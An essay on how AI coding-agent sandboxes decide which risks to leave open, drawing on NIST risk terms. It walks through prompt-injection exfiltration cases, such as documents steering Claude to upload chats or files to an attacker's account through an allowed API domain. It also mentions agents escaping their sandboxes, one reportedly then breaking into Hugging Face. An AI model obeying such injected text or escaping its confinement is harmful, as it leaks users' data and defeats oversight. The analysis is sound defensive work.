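# Choosing which risks an AI agent's sandbox accepts as out of scope

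## What it means for a sandbox to leave a risk out of scope

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an AI agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A coding agent's tools include the command line, so it can read and edit a project, install software and run tests without anyone watching each step. Without further limits, it does this with the permissions of the person who started it. A sandbox is an enforced boundary that narrows those permissions by restricting what the agent's processes can read, write, run and contact.

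Every useful sandbox leaves some paths open, because the agent has to reach the model that drives it and hand back its work. An open route is a path that the developer leaves usable for such a reason. Developers often call the risks that come with open routes "out of scope", a phrase that covers several different decisions.

### How a sandbox confines an agent

The sandbox boundary has to be enforced below the agent. An application can inspect a command before running it, but once the command starts another process, the application can't see what that process does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes attackers who exploit this gap by calling a restricted tool through an approved one. Operating system controls cover every process, however it started. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap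 on Linux, and all child processes inherit the same limits, according to Anthropic's documentation. Other sandboxes run the agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine still has to break out of it to reach the host.

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the workspace, the folder that holds the project, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The tool claude-sandbox, which wraps Claude Code for developers who work in containers, is stricter. According to its *Threat model*, it hides the home directory, where passwords and keys are often kept, and puts back only selected parts. Limits on writing matter because some files run automatically. For example, a shell's start-up file runs whenever the user opens a terminal, so an agent that can edit it can later get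 its own commands executed outside the sandbox.

Process isolation in claude-sandbox prevents the agent from inspecting or killing other processes, and from reaching the sockets that connect the container to the developer's editor.

Sandboxes usually restrict network access with an egress allowlist, a list of destinations the agent may contact. A proxy, a program that relays connections, checks each requested hostname against the list and forwards or refuses the connection. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it checks where a request goes but not what it contains. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, consider filtering by address and port necessary but insufficient, because an attacker's endpoint can share an address with a permitted service. Their sandbox can also filter web requests by method and path, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the confined program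 trusts a certificate that the sandbox supplies.

A credential is a key or token that lets its holder act with someone's authority. The safest place for it is outside the sandbox, because a secret that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the agent does. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives its virtual machine a weaker token for the session.

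### A failing test in a private repository

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a private repository (a project's code and history, stored on a service such as GitHub). The agent needs access to its model's API (the interface for calling the model), a package registry and the project files, as well as a way to return its work.

The API call sends private material out of the sandbox in normal operation, because the model can only reason about code it receives. The provider's hostname may also serve other functions, such as file storage, and a third party showed Anthropic that an attacker could use this to copy files out of Cowork.

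The test depends on libraries from a package registry. Strangers wrote them, and some run scripts during installation. Wang and Zheng therefore assume that a sandboxed process may execute code under an attacker's influence. They also point out that installation needs network access that the test should not keep, so one fixed policy for both steps gives the test more access than it needs.

An agent with access to the project files can read everything in the workspace, including any production passwords left there. claude-sandbox calls this the one irreducible exposure and tells developers to keep secrets elsewhere. Write access carries a separate danger. In NVIDIA's example, an agent adds a malicious hook (a command that a coding tool runs automatically on some event) to a repository's settings, and everyone who clones the repository then receives it.

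Returning the work usually means uploading changes to the repository (a push), which requires a token. claude-sandbox gives the agent this token, and its documentation calls this the sandbox's largest deliberate exposure. The documentation explains that bubblewrap cannot distinguish a legitimate push from a malicious one, since both use the same token. A broadly scoped token might also give the agent access to other repositories in the same organisation, or let it change the scripts that the hosting service runs after each push. The blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with its access, would then extend well beyond the failing test.

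### Why honest developers still face the risk

claude-sandbox takes the developer off its list of adversaries. What remains is text that the developer did not write. In a prompt injection, text in material that the agent reads steers it into following someone else's instructions. NVIDIA lists malicious repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), git histories and the instruction files that coding agents load at start-up among the carriers.

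The attack works because the model receives its instructions together with the material it reads. Pirch and colleagues found that all four general-purpose assistants they examined put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Their study did not cover coding agents, but the agent in the failing test example has the same problem. A library's README could contain a paragraph telling the agent to look for passwords in the project and include them in a debugging report, and the model would treat that paragraph as more text about the task.

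Wang and Zheng use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes this dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The agent in the example has all three from the start. They argue that confining a single process cannot break the combination, because a legitimate step often needs all three. They propose splitting a task into stages with different permissions instead.

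Better models lower the odds that an attack succeeds. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on its own Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure is probably more relevant to a widely used library, because an instruction planted there reaches many agents and the attacker can revise it.

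An honest user can also deliver the attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among its set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often people fall for such requests. A defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes fails here because the user had typed the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack. In the failing-test example, even those limits would not protect a password stored in the workspace if the attacker could collect it through a permitted destination.

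Sometimes there is no attacker. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists accidental leakage alongside prompt injection. Its example is an agent that reads the user's stored logins to save a step while setting up GitHub authentication. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent itself as the adversary, whatever the cause of its hostility.

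Prasakis also separates two jobs that the word "sandbox" tends to conflate. His "south boundary" protects the host, meaning the developer's machine and any files not shared with the agent. His "north boundary" lies between the sandbox and all other machines. It protects the shared data from exfiltration (unauthorised transfer out of the sandbox) and outsiders from the agent. He cites the OpenAI agents that chained several vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

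A separate kernel protects the host well but does very little to protect anyone else. An attacker who controls an agent with a push token can push code without escaping the sandbox. In the failing-test example, the project files could leave through the API, the registry or the push. They could also expose the developer to an attack, because the developer will later open and run what the agent wrote.

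### Three senses of "out of scope"

A sandbox's design may leave some threats unaddressed. Its threat model states which attackers and failures it is meant to withstand. Wang and Zheng's threat model for Sandlock excludes kernel vulnerabilities, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces), privileged local attackers and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources. Sandlock relies on the host kernel, so a kernel flaw defeats it, and the remedy has to come from another layer or from patching the kernel promptly.

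The push token, by contrast, works as its developer intended. The exposure exists because the agent needs the access the token provides, so there is no flaw to patch. The developer can narrow or remove that access, but this would hinder the agent's work somewhat.

"Out of scope" has a third use in vulnerability programmes, through which companies invite outsiders to report security flaws. A programme may declare that it will not treat certain reports as flaws. If a researcher shows that an injected instruction made the agent push a bad commit with a token the user supplied, the company could reply that the product behaved as designed. That decision settles how the report is classified but does not reduce the exposure. Other reports lead to changes in the product. Anthropic received several reports through its disclosure programme that code in a repository ran before Claude Code had asked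 whether the user trusted the folder, and it changed the product so that project settings load only after the user agrees.

The two senses of "out of scope" are easy to mix. claude-sandbox puts a defence out of scope if adding it would stop the agent from doing its job, or if it would commit the tool to more than isolating credentials can deliver. The first condition describes a route the agent needs, and the second describes a threat the design does not address. claude-sandbox's *Deliberately exposed and out of scope* has one table for what is deliberately exposed and another for what is out of scope, but the workspace appears in both. The distinction affects what a reader does next, since someone worried about the kernel should add a stronger layer, while someone worried about the workspace should move their secrets.

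A sandbox's scope can also change even when the threat stays the same. claude-sandbox used to let the agent contact machines on the internal network, but it has blocked them by default since 18 June 2026. Its users include laboratories with motion controllers that still have default passwords, where an intrusion could cause a physical accident.

### What it takes to accept a risk

Risk management has older and more exact terms for these decisions, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes many of them. Its *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) lists four responses to a negative risk, all of which apply to the push token.

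| Response | Meaning | Applied to the push token |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Stop the activity that creates the risk | Withhold the token; the developer reviews and pushes the changes |
| Mitigate, or reduce | Lower the likelihood or the damage to an acceptable level | Issue a token that covers one repository and expires within weeks |
| Transfer | Share part of the consequences with another party | Insure against the cost of a breach, though lost trust stays with the owner |
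| Accept | Take no further action except monitoring, because the risk lies within tolerance | Keep the token as it is and watch for pushes that nobody requested |

Some of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry *risk response* count sharing as a fifth response. A team can combine responses, and might narrow the token and then accept the risk that is left. NIST's glossary entry *residual risk* defines this as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". To be acceptable under NIST's glossary entry *Acceptable Risk*, the residual risk must fall within the organisation's defined risk appetite and tolerance.

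This condition is stricter than the reasoning in most sandbox documentation, which is that a route is open because the agent needs it. That need doesn't show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Under NIST's definitions, a team could have to give up a task because the route it requires is too risky.

NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a computer in an often unattended reception area. The chance of theft is 75% and the loss would be $2,000, so the exposure is $1,500. The owner confirms that the computer holds no confidential information and accepts the risk, although theft is likely, because so little is at stake. Sandbox developers usually accept risks without such a calculation, since few teams could put a comparable percentage on an injected instruction reaching their agent, and the loss depends on what the agent's token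 and workspace expose.

NIST says that accepting a risk does not make it negligible, and that the organisation must keep monitoring and reporting it. Ignoring a risk is not a permitted response, because that amounts to accepting it passively. The decision to accept a risk belongs to the risk owner, the person or unit that has authority over the matter and bears the loss. NIST observes that many notorious incidents happened after lower-level managers accepted serious risks without senior leaders knowing.

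A sandbox's developers write its accepted-risk list, the record of what it leaves open on purpose, but the private repository belongs to someone else. The developers can decide to leave a route open and disclose that decision. Only the repository's owner can accept the risk to the code, and an owner who never reads the list has accepted it passively.

There are four views on what a developer should do about the routes a sandbox leaves open, and one product can follow several of them. The first is that a developer may leave open whatever the agent cannot work without, provided the documentation names the exposure and gives the reason. The second is that permission to contact a service should cover only the operations the task requires. The third, which is more demanding, is that the authority should stay outside the sandbox, where a separate component called a broker holds the credential and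 checks requests before carrying them out. The fourth is that the user should handle the remaining risks. NVIDIA's guidance does this when it treats inaccurate or manipulated output from an agent as a user-level responsibility.

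## Accepting what the agent cannot work without, and saying so

The first view starts from the fact that developers can turn off a sandbox they find too restrictive. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) expect that most developers who are asked to approve each command will give in and choose "allow all", or look for a way around the prompts. They gave their own sandbox, Terok, many convenience features so that people would accept it in place of insecure systems.

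A company also loses useful work when it doesn't deploy an agent. Anthropic weighs this loss, which grows as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, against the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. Coding agents are also hard to confine tightly. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of the security of its agent workflows, explains that keeping secrets away from the agent makes it safer, but coding requires broad access to compilers, interpreters, scripts and the state of the repository.

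These arguments justify opening some routes, but not leaving the sandbox open by default. In the best version of the first view, the sandbox starts closed and the developer opens a route only for a reason they publish. Apache Magpie proposes such a boundary. An agent can currently reach anything the developer's account can, and the proposal would limit it to the project folder and a short, auditable list of declared resources.

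### The rule in claude-sandbox

claude-sandbox is a good specimen because its developers have published a reason for each opening. They put a defence in scope if it closes a path to credentials or to control of the host, and if the sandbox can close that path without breaking Claude's job. Clearing the shell's environment variables passes easily, because Claude doesn't need the passwords that they often contain. Hiding the sockets that lead to the developer's editor passes for the same reason.

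The claude-sandbox developers settled the tool's scope on 10 May 2026, before designing any defence. *A credential-isolation tool, not a general-purpose sandbox* (2026) adds a practical reason for not promising to contain arbitrary code: people would file bug reports about threats the tool never claimed to stop. Kernel exploits and Claude's access to the workspace are therefore "documented non-goals, not bugs".

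The rule works best on routes that nobody has thought of yet. Claude sees only the listed parts of the home directory, so if the developer installs a new tool next month, its credentials usually stay hidden without any change to the list, as claude-sandbox's *Isolate with bwrap* points out. With a blocklist, those credentials would be exposed until someone added them.

### The exposures and their reasons

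Claude can read and write files in the workspace because it is run to edit the project, but that doesn't determine how large the workspace should be. An early version let the agent change every project in the developer's container. claude-sandbox's *Treat the read-write workspace as untrusted* (2026) records the decision to limit this access to the current project. The developers also moved the sandbox's settings out of the workspace, because an agent under an attacker's control could have added a line that made the whole file system writable at the next launch.

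claude-sandbox exposes the login tokens for GitHub and GitLab so that Claude can push code. According to its table of exposures, this also lets git authenticate without opening a login window. Other files in the same configuration folder stay hidden. A user who doesn't need to push can set an option that removes both tokens, and pushes then fail by design. The developers evidently don't think every session needs the tokens, but they include them by default.

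Claude's state is writable too, including its settings, its account token and its skills (reusable sets of instructions). Without the token, the user would have to log in at every launch. The installer keeps this state in a folder that other containers can mount, so an attacker who controls one session could leave instructions there for an agent on a different project.

The sandbox also opens the folders where programs keep plugins, data and caches, so that tools installed on the host work without an entry for each. claude-sandbox's *Sandbox internals* acknowledges that this is a bet that programs will follow convention and keep credentials in a separate configuration folder. The sandbox hides that folder, except for the GitHub and GitLab tokens. A tool that ignores the convention would expose its credentials, and the user has to check for this when installing a tool.

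In claude-sandbox's *Leave network egress open; egress filtering is out of scope* (2026), the developers left the whole network reachable because Claude needs the model's API, the code-hosting services and the package registries. They blocked internal machines by default a month later, but the agent can still contact any public address, which is far more access than those three kinds of destination require. The developers leave filtering by domain to Claude Code's built-in sandbox and recommend running both sandboxes.

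The developers also accept one exposure that Claude doesn't need for its work. The agent can list the processes running in the developer's container, along with the commands that started them, because the usual way of hiding them fails in the nested containers that the tool's users run. The developers consider this a disclosure of information but say it doesn't leak credentials, since the kernel still protects the processes' memory and environment variables. However, if someone typed a password as part of a command, the agent could probably read it.

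### Where other projects draw the line

Vyskočil and colleagues sort risks by whether a technical safeguard exists. They trust the host, its kernel and the container software, but not the agent or any code it produces. They match safeguards to risks and discuss twelve combinations that the safeguards address and two that are out of scope.

One of the two is dependence on the model provider, which sees the code and data, could send the agent malicious commands, and could raise its prices or end the service. Vyskočil and colleagues suggest keeping a fallback, such as a model that the user's own institution runs. They see no technical solution to the other risk, that programmers may lose their skills. The agent needs a model, so some of the provider risk would also be acceptable under the first view. But skill loss isn't a route out of the sandbox, so the first view's test doesn't apply to it.

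Several of the twelve combinations are not closed risks, because they depend on the user reviewing the agent's changes before passing them on to the main repository. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review is a burden and that covert malicious code is hard to spot.

Docker's sandboxes confine the agent to a small virtual machine, where it has administrator rights and can install packages, run containers and change any file. Docker doesn't justify each of these permissions separately because the virtual machine contains their effects. Its documentation focuses on what crosses the virtual machine's boundary, and Docker warns about two risks in particular. First, in the default mode, the agent edits the developer's real files, including some that run automatically. Git hooks are especially risky because changes to them don't appear in git's list of changes. Second, some entries on the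 default list of allowed domains are very broad, including one that covers many Google services besides those for AI.

agent_sandbox, a tool for running coding agents on shared research computers, turns its scope into a rule for bug reports. Its *Security Policy* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an agent get past a protection that the sandbox claims to enforce. A researcher who reads a hidden file has found one. A researcher who uploads the project to a stranger's server has not, because the tool doesn't claim to isolate the network.

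### A procedure for testing necessity

None of these projects sets out its reasoning as a procedure, but what they share amounts to five steps:

1. Name the function. Describe what the agent has to achieve without mentioning the route. "Return the fix to the developer" is a function, while "push to GitHub" is already a route.
2. Name the route exactly, with its destination or path, its credential, and whether the agent can write as well as read.
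3. Ask whether a narrower route would serve. If the function still works with the narrower one, the wider one was not necessary.
4. Limit the damage that an attacker could do through the route that is left.
5. State what remains, in terms that the owner of the data can act on.

For the failing test, the steps might come out as follows.

| Function | Usual route | Narrower route | Limit on the damage | What remains |
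|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the model | The provider's API, with the key inside the sandbox | The same API, with a proxy outside the sandbox adding the key | Keep unrelated private material out of the workspace | The provider receives whatever the agent sends |
| Install libraries | Package registries, open for the whole session | One registry, open only during installation | Keep credentials away from install scripts | A malicious library can run inside the sandbox |
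| Read and edit the project | The developer's real folder | A private copy | Keep secrets outside the project folder | The agent can read everything in the project |
| Return the fix | A push token | A copy from which the developer fetches the changes | Review the changes before running or merging them | The developer may miss a malicious change |

Docker's clone mode provides the private copy. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the agent works on its own clone inside the virtual machine, and the developer then fetches the result. The agent cannot alter the original repository on the developer's machine, but it can read all of it, including password files that git ignores. Docker also offers a sandbox with no shared folder. That would hide those files, but the agent would have to get the private repository from elsewhere, which would probably require a credential.

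The procedure also catches a route the developer may not know about. By default, Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent, a program that proves the developer's identity to other machines, into the sandbox. The private keys stay outside, but any process inside can use the program to authenticate as the developer. If the network rules allow the connection, the coding agent could push to every repository that accepts the developer's key. A developer who uses clone mode to avoid giving out a push token should therefore turn off the forwarding.

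On this analysis, the agent does not need the push token to fix the failing test. Terok's design supports this conclusion, since its agent pushes to a local copy of the repository and the user decides what to forward. claude-sandbox states that pushing code requires the token, which is true of pushing straight to GitHub. But the developer in the example only needs to get the fix back, and can fetch it in one extra step. If an agent had to publish fixes overnight, with nobody there to fetch them, some way of pushing might well be necessary.

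### What "necessary" can mean

The procedure depends on what counts as necessary, and developers use the word in several senses. Some routes are necessary for any use, since every coding agent needs a model and some of the project's files. Even then, there may be a choice about where to send the code, because an institution that runs its own model can keep it in-house.

Other routes are necessary only for some users. The agent_sandbox developers allow a system call that can run a program from memory without saving it to disk, because blocking it breaks CUDA, PyTorch and JAX, which are widely used for machine learning on graphics processors. This is a reasonable default on a research cluster, but a user who only processes text files takes on the same risk without benefiting. The developers also allow several other risky calls for debuggers, profilers and similar tools, and they plan an optional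 setting to block those calls where nobody needs them.

Default network lists raise the same problem. According to an earlier version of Docker's *Policies*, users could start with an open network, a locked-down one, or a "Balanced" setting that blocks everything except common development sites. Guidance from the University of Cambridge suggests starting with Balanced and widening it deliberately. This is sensible advice for a large organisation, but a list of common sites will nearly always include some that a given project doesn't use, and the failing test may need only one registry.

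Convenience is a weaker reason. Two of the reasons given in claude-sandbox are that the user avoids a login window and that plugins work without further set-up. The supporters of the first view are right that people abandon irritating tools, but the developer should say that the route saves a login, so that users can decide whether this justifies the exposure. If the developer writes only that the agent needs the route, users won't know they have that choice.

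Koda's *Sandbox* uses convenience to justify much more access. Koda is a coding agent whose file-reading tools can open any file the operating system permits, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. One reason its developers give is that people often ask for work involving a neighbouring repository. That is a reason to let the agent read that repository, but not the keys.

Sometimes a route is open because nobody has built a narrower one. The agent_sandbox policy says the network is open because the agent needs its API, but adds that selective forwarding is "not yet implemented". It also calls writable configuration folders an inherent requirement, although they let an agent in one project read session data from others. The next sentence suggests giving each project its own copy of the folders, which would apparently avoid the problem. Limited development time is a legitimate reason to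 leave a route open for now, but it is different from the agent needing that route, and a user who sees it stated can ask when the work will be done.

### Lists that developers write about their own tools

A sandbox's developers benefit from reading "necessary" broadly, since they don't have to fix the exposures they accept. Under the agent_sandbox rule, they also decide which reports count. If they cannot fix a flaw promptly, they document it as a known limitation, and later reports of it would then be out of scope. But a report about a listed limitation still counts if it shows a worse effect than the list describes, and the developers ask researchers to report doubtful cases anyway.

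Outsiders can also compare projects. Koda's developers argue that blocking access to credentials is "security theater" while the network stays open, because an agent could get the same tokens from environment variables or a command-line tool. claude-sandbox also leaves the public internet open, but it hides most credential files and clears the environment variables, so an agent has less to send out. The comparison suggests that the Koda developers' argument is a reason to close the other paths too, rather than to leave the files open.

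Supporters of the first view have a good reply to the complaint about self-written lists, which is that undisclosed exposure is worse. The agent can read the workspace whether or not developers disclose it, but users who know about this access can move production passwords elsewhere. claude-sandbox lists a mitigation beside nearly every out-of-scope item, such as patching the kernel or putting the container behind a separate network filter. Apache Magpie warns that an attacker might smuggle data out through an allowed content host and asks users to review the allowlist whenever they add a tool. If critics treated every such admission as a defect, developers would probably publish vaguer lists.

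This is a strong argument for publishing the list, but it doesn't show that each item belongs on it. Koda's developers state plainly that a command could read an SSH key and send it to an attacker, but disclosing the risk doesn't make the key any safer.

Disclosure also helps only if it is accurate. One page of Docker's documentation describes a shared store of skills as read-only for agents by default, but also as writable unless the user opts out. Docker's *Default security posture* supports the read-only description, but a user who needs to be sure would have to check the sandbox itself. Koda's page lists an outbound network policy among its mitigations but later describes network restriction as separate future work.

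A list also doesn't help if the sandbox isn't running. When the required software is missing on Linux, Koda runs commands without a sandbox and logs a warning. The claude-sandbox installer stops if the host cannot support the sandbox, because its developers consider a silent fallback a failure in itself, according to the project's *Locked-down defences*.

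## Limiting calls to the model provider's API to the function needed

On the second view, an agent's need for a service justifies allowing only the operations its task requires. A coding agent needs the model provider's API to send text to a model and get a reply, but an egress allowlist that names only the host also permits the API's other functions, such as file storage, for any customer's account. Two demonstrations against Anthropic's products showed how an attacker could use this extra access.

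### How files left through an allowed domain

Claude can run code for users of its chat interface. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes a setting that limits this code's network access to approved package managers, to balance functionality and security. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger looked up the domains that the setting allows. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that he stopped at the first entry, api.anthropic.com.

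Anthropic's Files API stores documents in the account whose API key is sent with the request, and the sandbox did not require that key to belong to the user. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document from an attacker. Instructions in the document made Claude save the user's latest chat to a file and upload it to the attacker's account with the attacker's key, so the attacker didn't have to steal a password or run a server. One upload could carry 30 MB, and an attacker could send several.

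Rehberger reported this on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying the problem was a matter of model safety. Rehberger argued in his write-up that the default network setting was a security vulnerability because an adversary could exploit it. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such reports are in scope and that it should not have closed this one, but the route stayed open.

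Two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that Cowork had the same weakness. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file from the internet that contains hidden instructions. Cowork then sends a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account without requiring anyone's approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration and also succeeded in a separate test with Opus 4.5, which it describes as more resistant to injection.

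These demonstrations show that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. Claude refused Rehberger's instructions for some time before he found a version it followed reliably. PromptArmor's more important complaint was that the remaining defence relied on users. Anthropic had advised them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions, which PromptArmor thought unreasonable to ask of people who aren't programmers. Apostol (2026) reported on 16 January, in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

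### Why the allowlist worked and still failed

Anthropic published its own account in May 2026. In Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the machine had to reach the API for the product to work. The egress proxy checked the upload's destination and forwarded the request because the domain was approved. The data was exfiltrated even though, in Anthropic's words, the sandbox "worked perfectly."

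Anthropic's engineers had mistakenly taken an allowlist entry to mean that Claude could safely talk to a domain. They now suggest reading it as a "capability grant", because adding a domain gives the code in the sandbox every function that the domain offers. By allowing api.anthropic.com, they had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, including a stranger's.

The same reasoning applies to services other than model APIs. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns that any service that accepts authenticated writes can carry data out if the attacker supplies the credential. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript libraries. In the failing-test example, an injected instruction could make the agent publish the private code there, even though the developer probably thinks of the registry as a place to download from.

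A developer's accepted-risk list should state what each permission makes possible. For example, an entry could say "Code in the sandbox can upload files to any Anthropic account," so that the owner of the files can decide whether to bear that risk. "The agent can contact api.anthropic.com" describes the same access but sounds harmless to most readers.

### What the repair checks

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy uses credential binding, which means it forwards a request only if the request carries the token issued to the machine for its session. If an injected instruction supplies an attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request.

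The proxy also blocks headers (settings sent with a web request) that would let a caller make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Otherwise, a request with the right token could cause a connection that the sandbox's allowlist would refuse, because the connection would start from Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, even though it runs the API, because the attacker's key is genuine and customers upload files with their own keys all the time. Detecting the theft would require evidence that the request began inside somebody else's Cowork session. Anthropic explains that a Cowork request looks the same to the server as a request from any other API client, so its origin can be identified only in the virtual machine. Network addresses would not help much, because Cowork ran on users' own computers at the time, and any other program there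 could call the API from the same address. Anthropic's cloud has a similar limitation, since its services share one range of outgoing addresses and organisations can't get dedicated ones.

Rehberger had proposed much the same remedy in his original write-up, suggesting that the sandbox restrict Claude to communicating only with the logged-in user's account.

The repair limits which account the agent can use more than which API functions it can call. A request with the session's token can still do whatever the token permits, so an injected instruction might be able to store a file in the user's own account. This is a much smaller exposure than before, because the attacker would then need another way to retrieve the file. But on a strict reading of the second view, the agent should not be able to store files at all unless its task requires it.

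Anthropic's products have also changed since the repair. Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, according to *Use Claude Cowork safely*. Claude Code can also run in the cloud, where the default allowlist still begins with api.anthropic.com. Outbound traffic from these cloud sessions passes through a security proxy that, according to Anthropic, applies rate limits, prevents abuse and protects against malicious requests. That description doesn't specify whether the proxy checks which account a request uses.

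### Whether commands need the API at all

An agent includes a program that calls the model and runs the commands the model generates. These commands can run in a different place from the program itself. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and the main program runs outside it. The list of domains that commands may reach is empty by default. In Claude's chat product, an organisation can turn off network access, and Claude can still run code and build spreadsheets with the packages already installed. In both designs, only the program that calls the model needs access to the model's API.

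Anthropic also moved the program that calls the model out of Cowork's virtual machine, because Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic originally let the machine reach the API because Cowork could not function otherwise. That reason looks weaker now that only commands run inside the machine.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Science, its research application, covers the app's own connections, such as the one to the Claude API, separately from the domains that analysis code may contact through a filtering proxy. The sandbox also blocks common destinations for moving data out, including anonymous upload sites, and users cannot remove any of them from the blocklist.

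The easiest fix for the failing test would be to leave the model provider's API off the list of destinations the commands can reach, since they need only one package registry. An injected command that tries to upload files to the API would then fail at the destination check, and the developer wouldn't have to decrypt any traffic.

However, the program outside the sandbox then has more authority than the commands inside. In Claude Code, it decides whether a command runs in the sandbox, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. Claude Code's web-fetching tool also runs outside the sandbox, so the list of allowed domains doesn't limit it. Cowork's original design put the whole agent inside, as claude-sandbox also does, so no outside program could grant an exception. This is an advantage, but the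 developer then has to let calls to the model out of the sandbox and decide how to restrict them.

### Four ways to narrow a model call

| Method | What it stops | What it costs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by destination | Connections to hosts that are not on the list | Very little, since the proxy doesn't decrypt anything | Every function and every account at an allowed host |
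| Filter by path and method | Functions the agent doesn't need, such as file storage | Decryption, and rules that someone must update when the API changes | The permitted functions, under anybody's key |
| Bind the credential | Requests to anyone else's account | Decryption, and a separate token for each session | Whatever the token permits in the user's own account |
| Hold the key in a broker | Theft of the user's key | A service to run and protect outside the sandbox | Misuse of the key through the broker, and any direct route to the provider |

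Destination filters vary in strength. Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the hostname supplied by the connecting program, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts not on the allowlist. Sandlock, the sandbox by Wang and Zheng, looks up the address of each permitted hostname once at the start and uses it for the whole run, so an attacker cannot redirect the name later. It also rejects wildcard entries, which could admit an attacker's site along with the intended one.

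A destination filter can separate accounts if the service gives each customer a different hostname. For cloud storage, Claude Science blocks several common addresses that identify the customer's storage area in the path, but users can allow an address that identifies it in the hostname. Model providers could presumably support the same approach by giving each organisation its own hostname and refusing other organisations' keys there. The sandbox would then get most of the benefit of credential binding without decrypting anything. As long as all customers share one hostname, something has to read the request to tell their accounts apart.

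A method filter allows or blocks a request based on its HTTP method, which indicates whether the request reads or sends data. Superconductor, a service for running coding agents, has a read-only rule that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. This rule suits a documentation site but not a model API, because model calls use POST. File uploads use POST too, so a method filter can't distinguish them from model calls. Read-only access can also leak data. PromptArmor gives the example of online forms that accept submissions through GET requests.

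A path rule works better here, because a proxy that allowed model messages but refused file storage would have stopped both demonstrations. But Rehberger first considered sending the stolen data as ordinary messages to the attacker's account, and chose the Files API because it was more effective. A path rule alone would still allow those messages. Credential binding would block them, because the attacker's key fails whatever function the request uses. A developer who can build only one of these checks at first should start with the credential and add path rules later to narrow what the session's token can do.

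Anthropic recommends using a broker to keep credentials away from the agent. Besides adding the key, the broker can restrict which endpoints the agent uses and log every call. Claude Code has a setting that sends model calls to such a broker unencrypted, so the broker can inspect them without the sandbox having to trust an extra certificate.

Hiding the user's key would not by itself have prevented either demonstration, because the attacker used a different key. That key still works if code in the sandbox can contact the provider directly. To prevent this, the developer has to block direct contact and make the broker discard any credential that arrives with a request. Every call then uses the user's key, which amounts to credential binding. A broker that also permits only model messages comes close to satisfying the second view.

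Some features that hide keys do less than this. Claude Code has an experimental option that gives commands a placeholder instead of a credential, and its proxy substitutes the real value in outgoing requests. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to do this, but Anthropic states that the decryption adds no content filtering. Unless the user specifies which hosts may receive the credential, the proxy sends it to every allowed domain that a command contacts with the placeholder. Claude Code's cloud sessions can keep keys outside the virtual machine in a similar way, but they never add a user's stored secret to requests to Anthropic's own API.

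OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mechanism. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a proxy between the Codex sandbox and the network that can allow, refuse or decrypt a connection, depending on the policy.

All four methods work only on traffic that passes through them. Cowork's network settings, for example, don't apply to web search, web fetching or connectors (links to outside services such as a mailbox). If an organisation narrows its API rules but leaves a connector able to send email, data can still leave by email.

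### What the provider still receives

The four filters check where a request goes, what function it uses and whose account it belongs to, but not what it contains. A model call with the right token and path would pass whether it contained the failing test or a production password that the agent found in the same folder. devsandbox, an open-source sandbox, can also scan traffic for secrets and redact them. Scanning may catch a key with a recognisable format, but it can't hold back private source code that the model needs to read.

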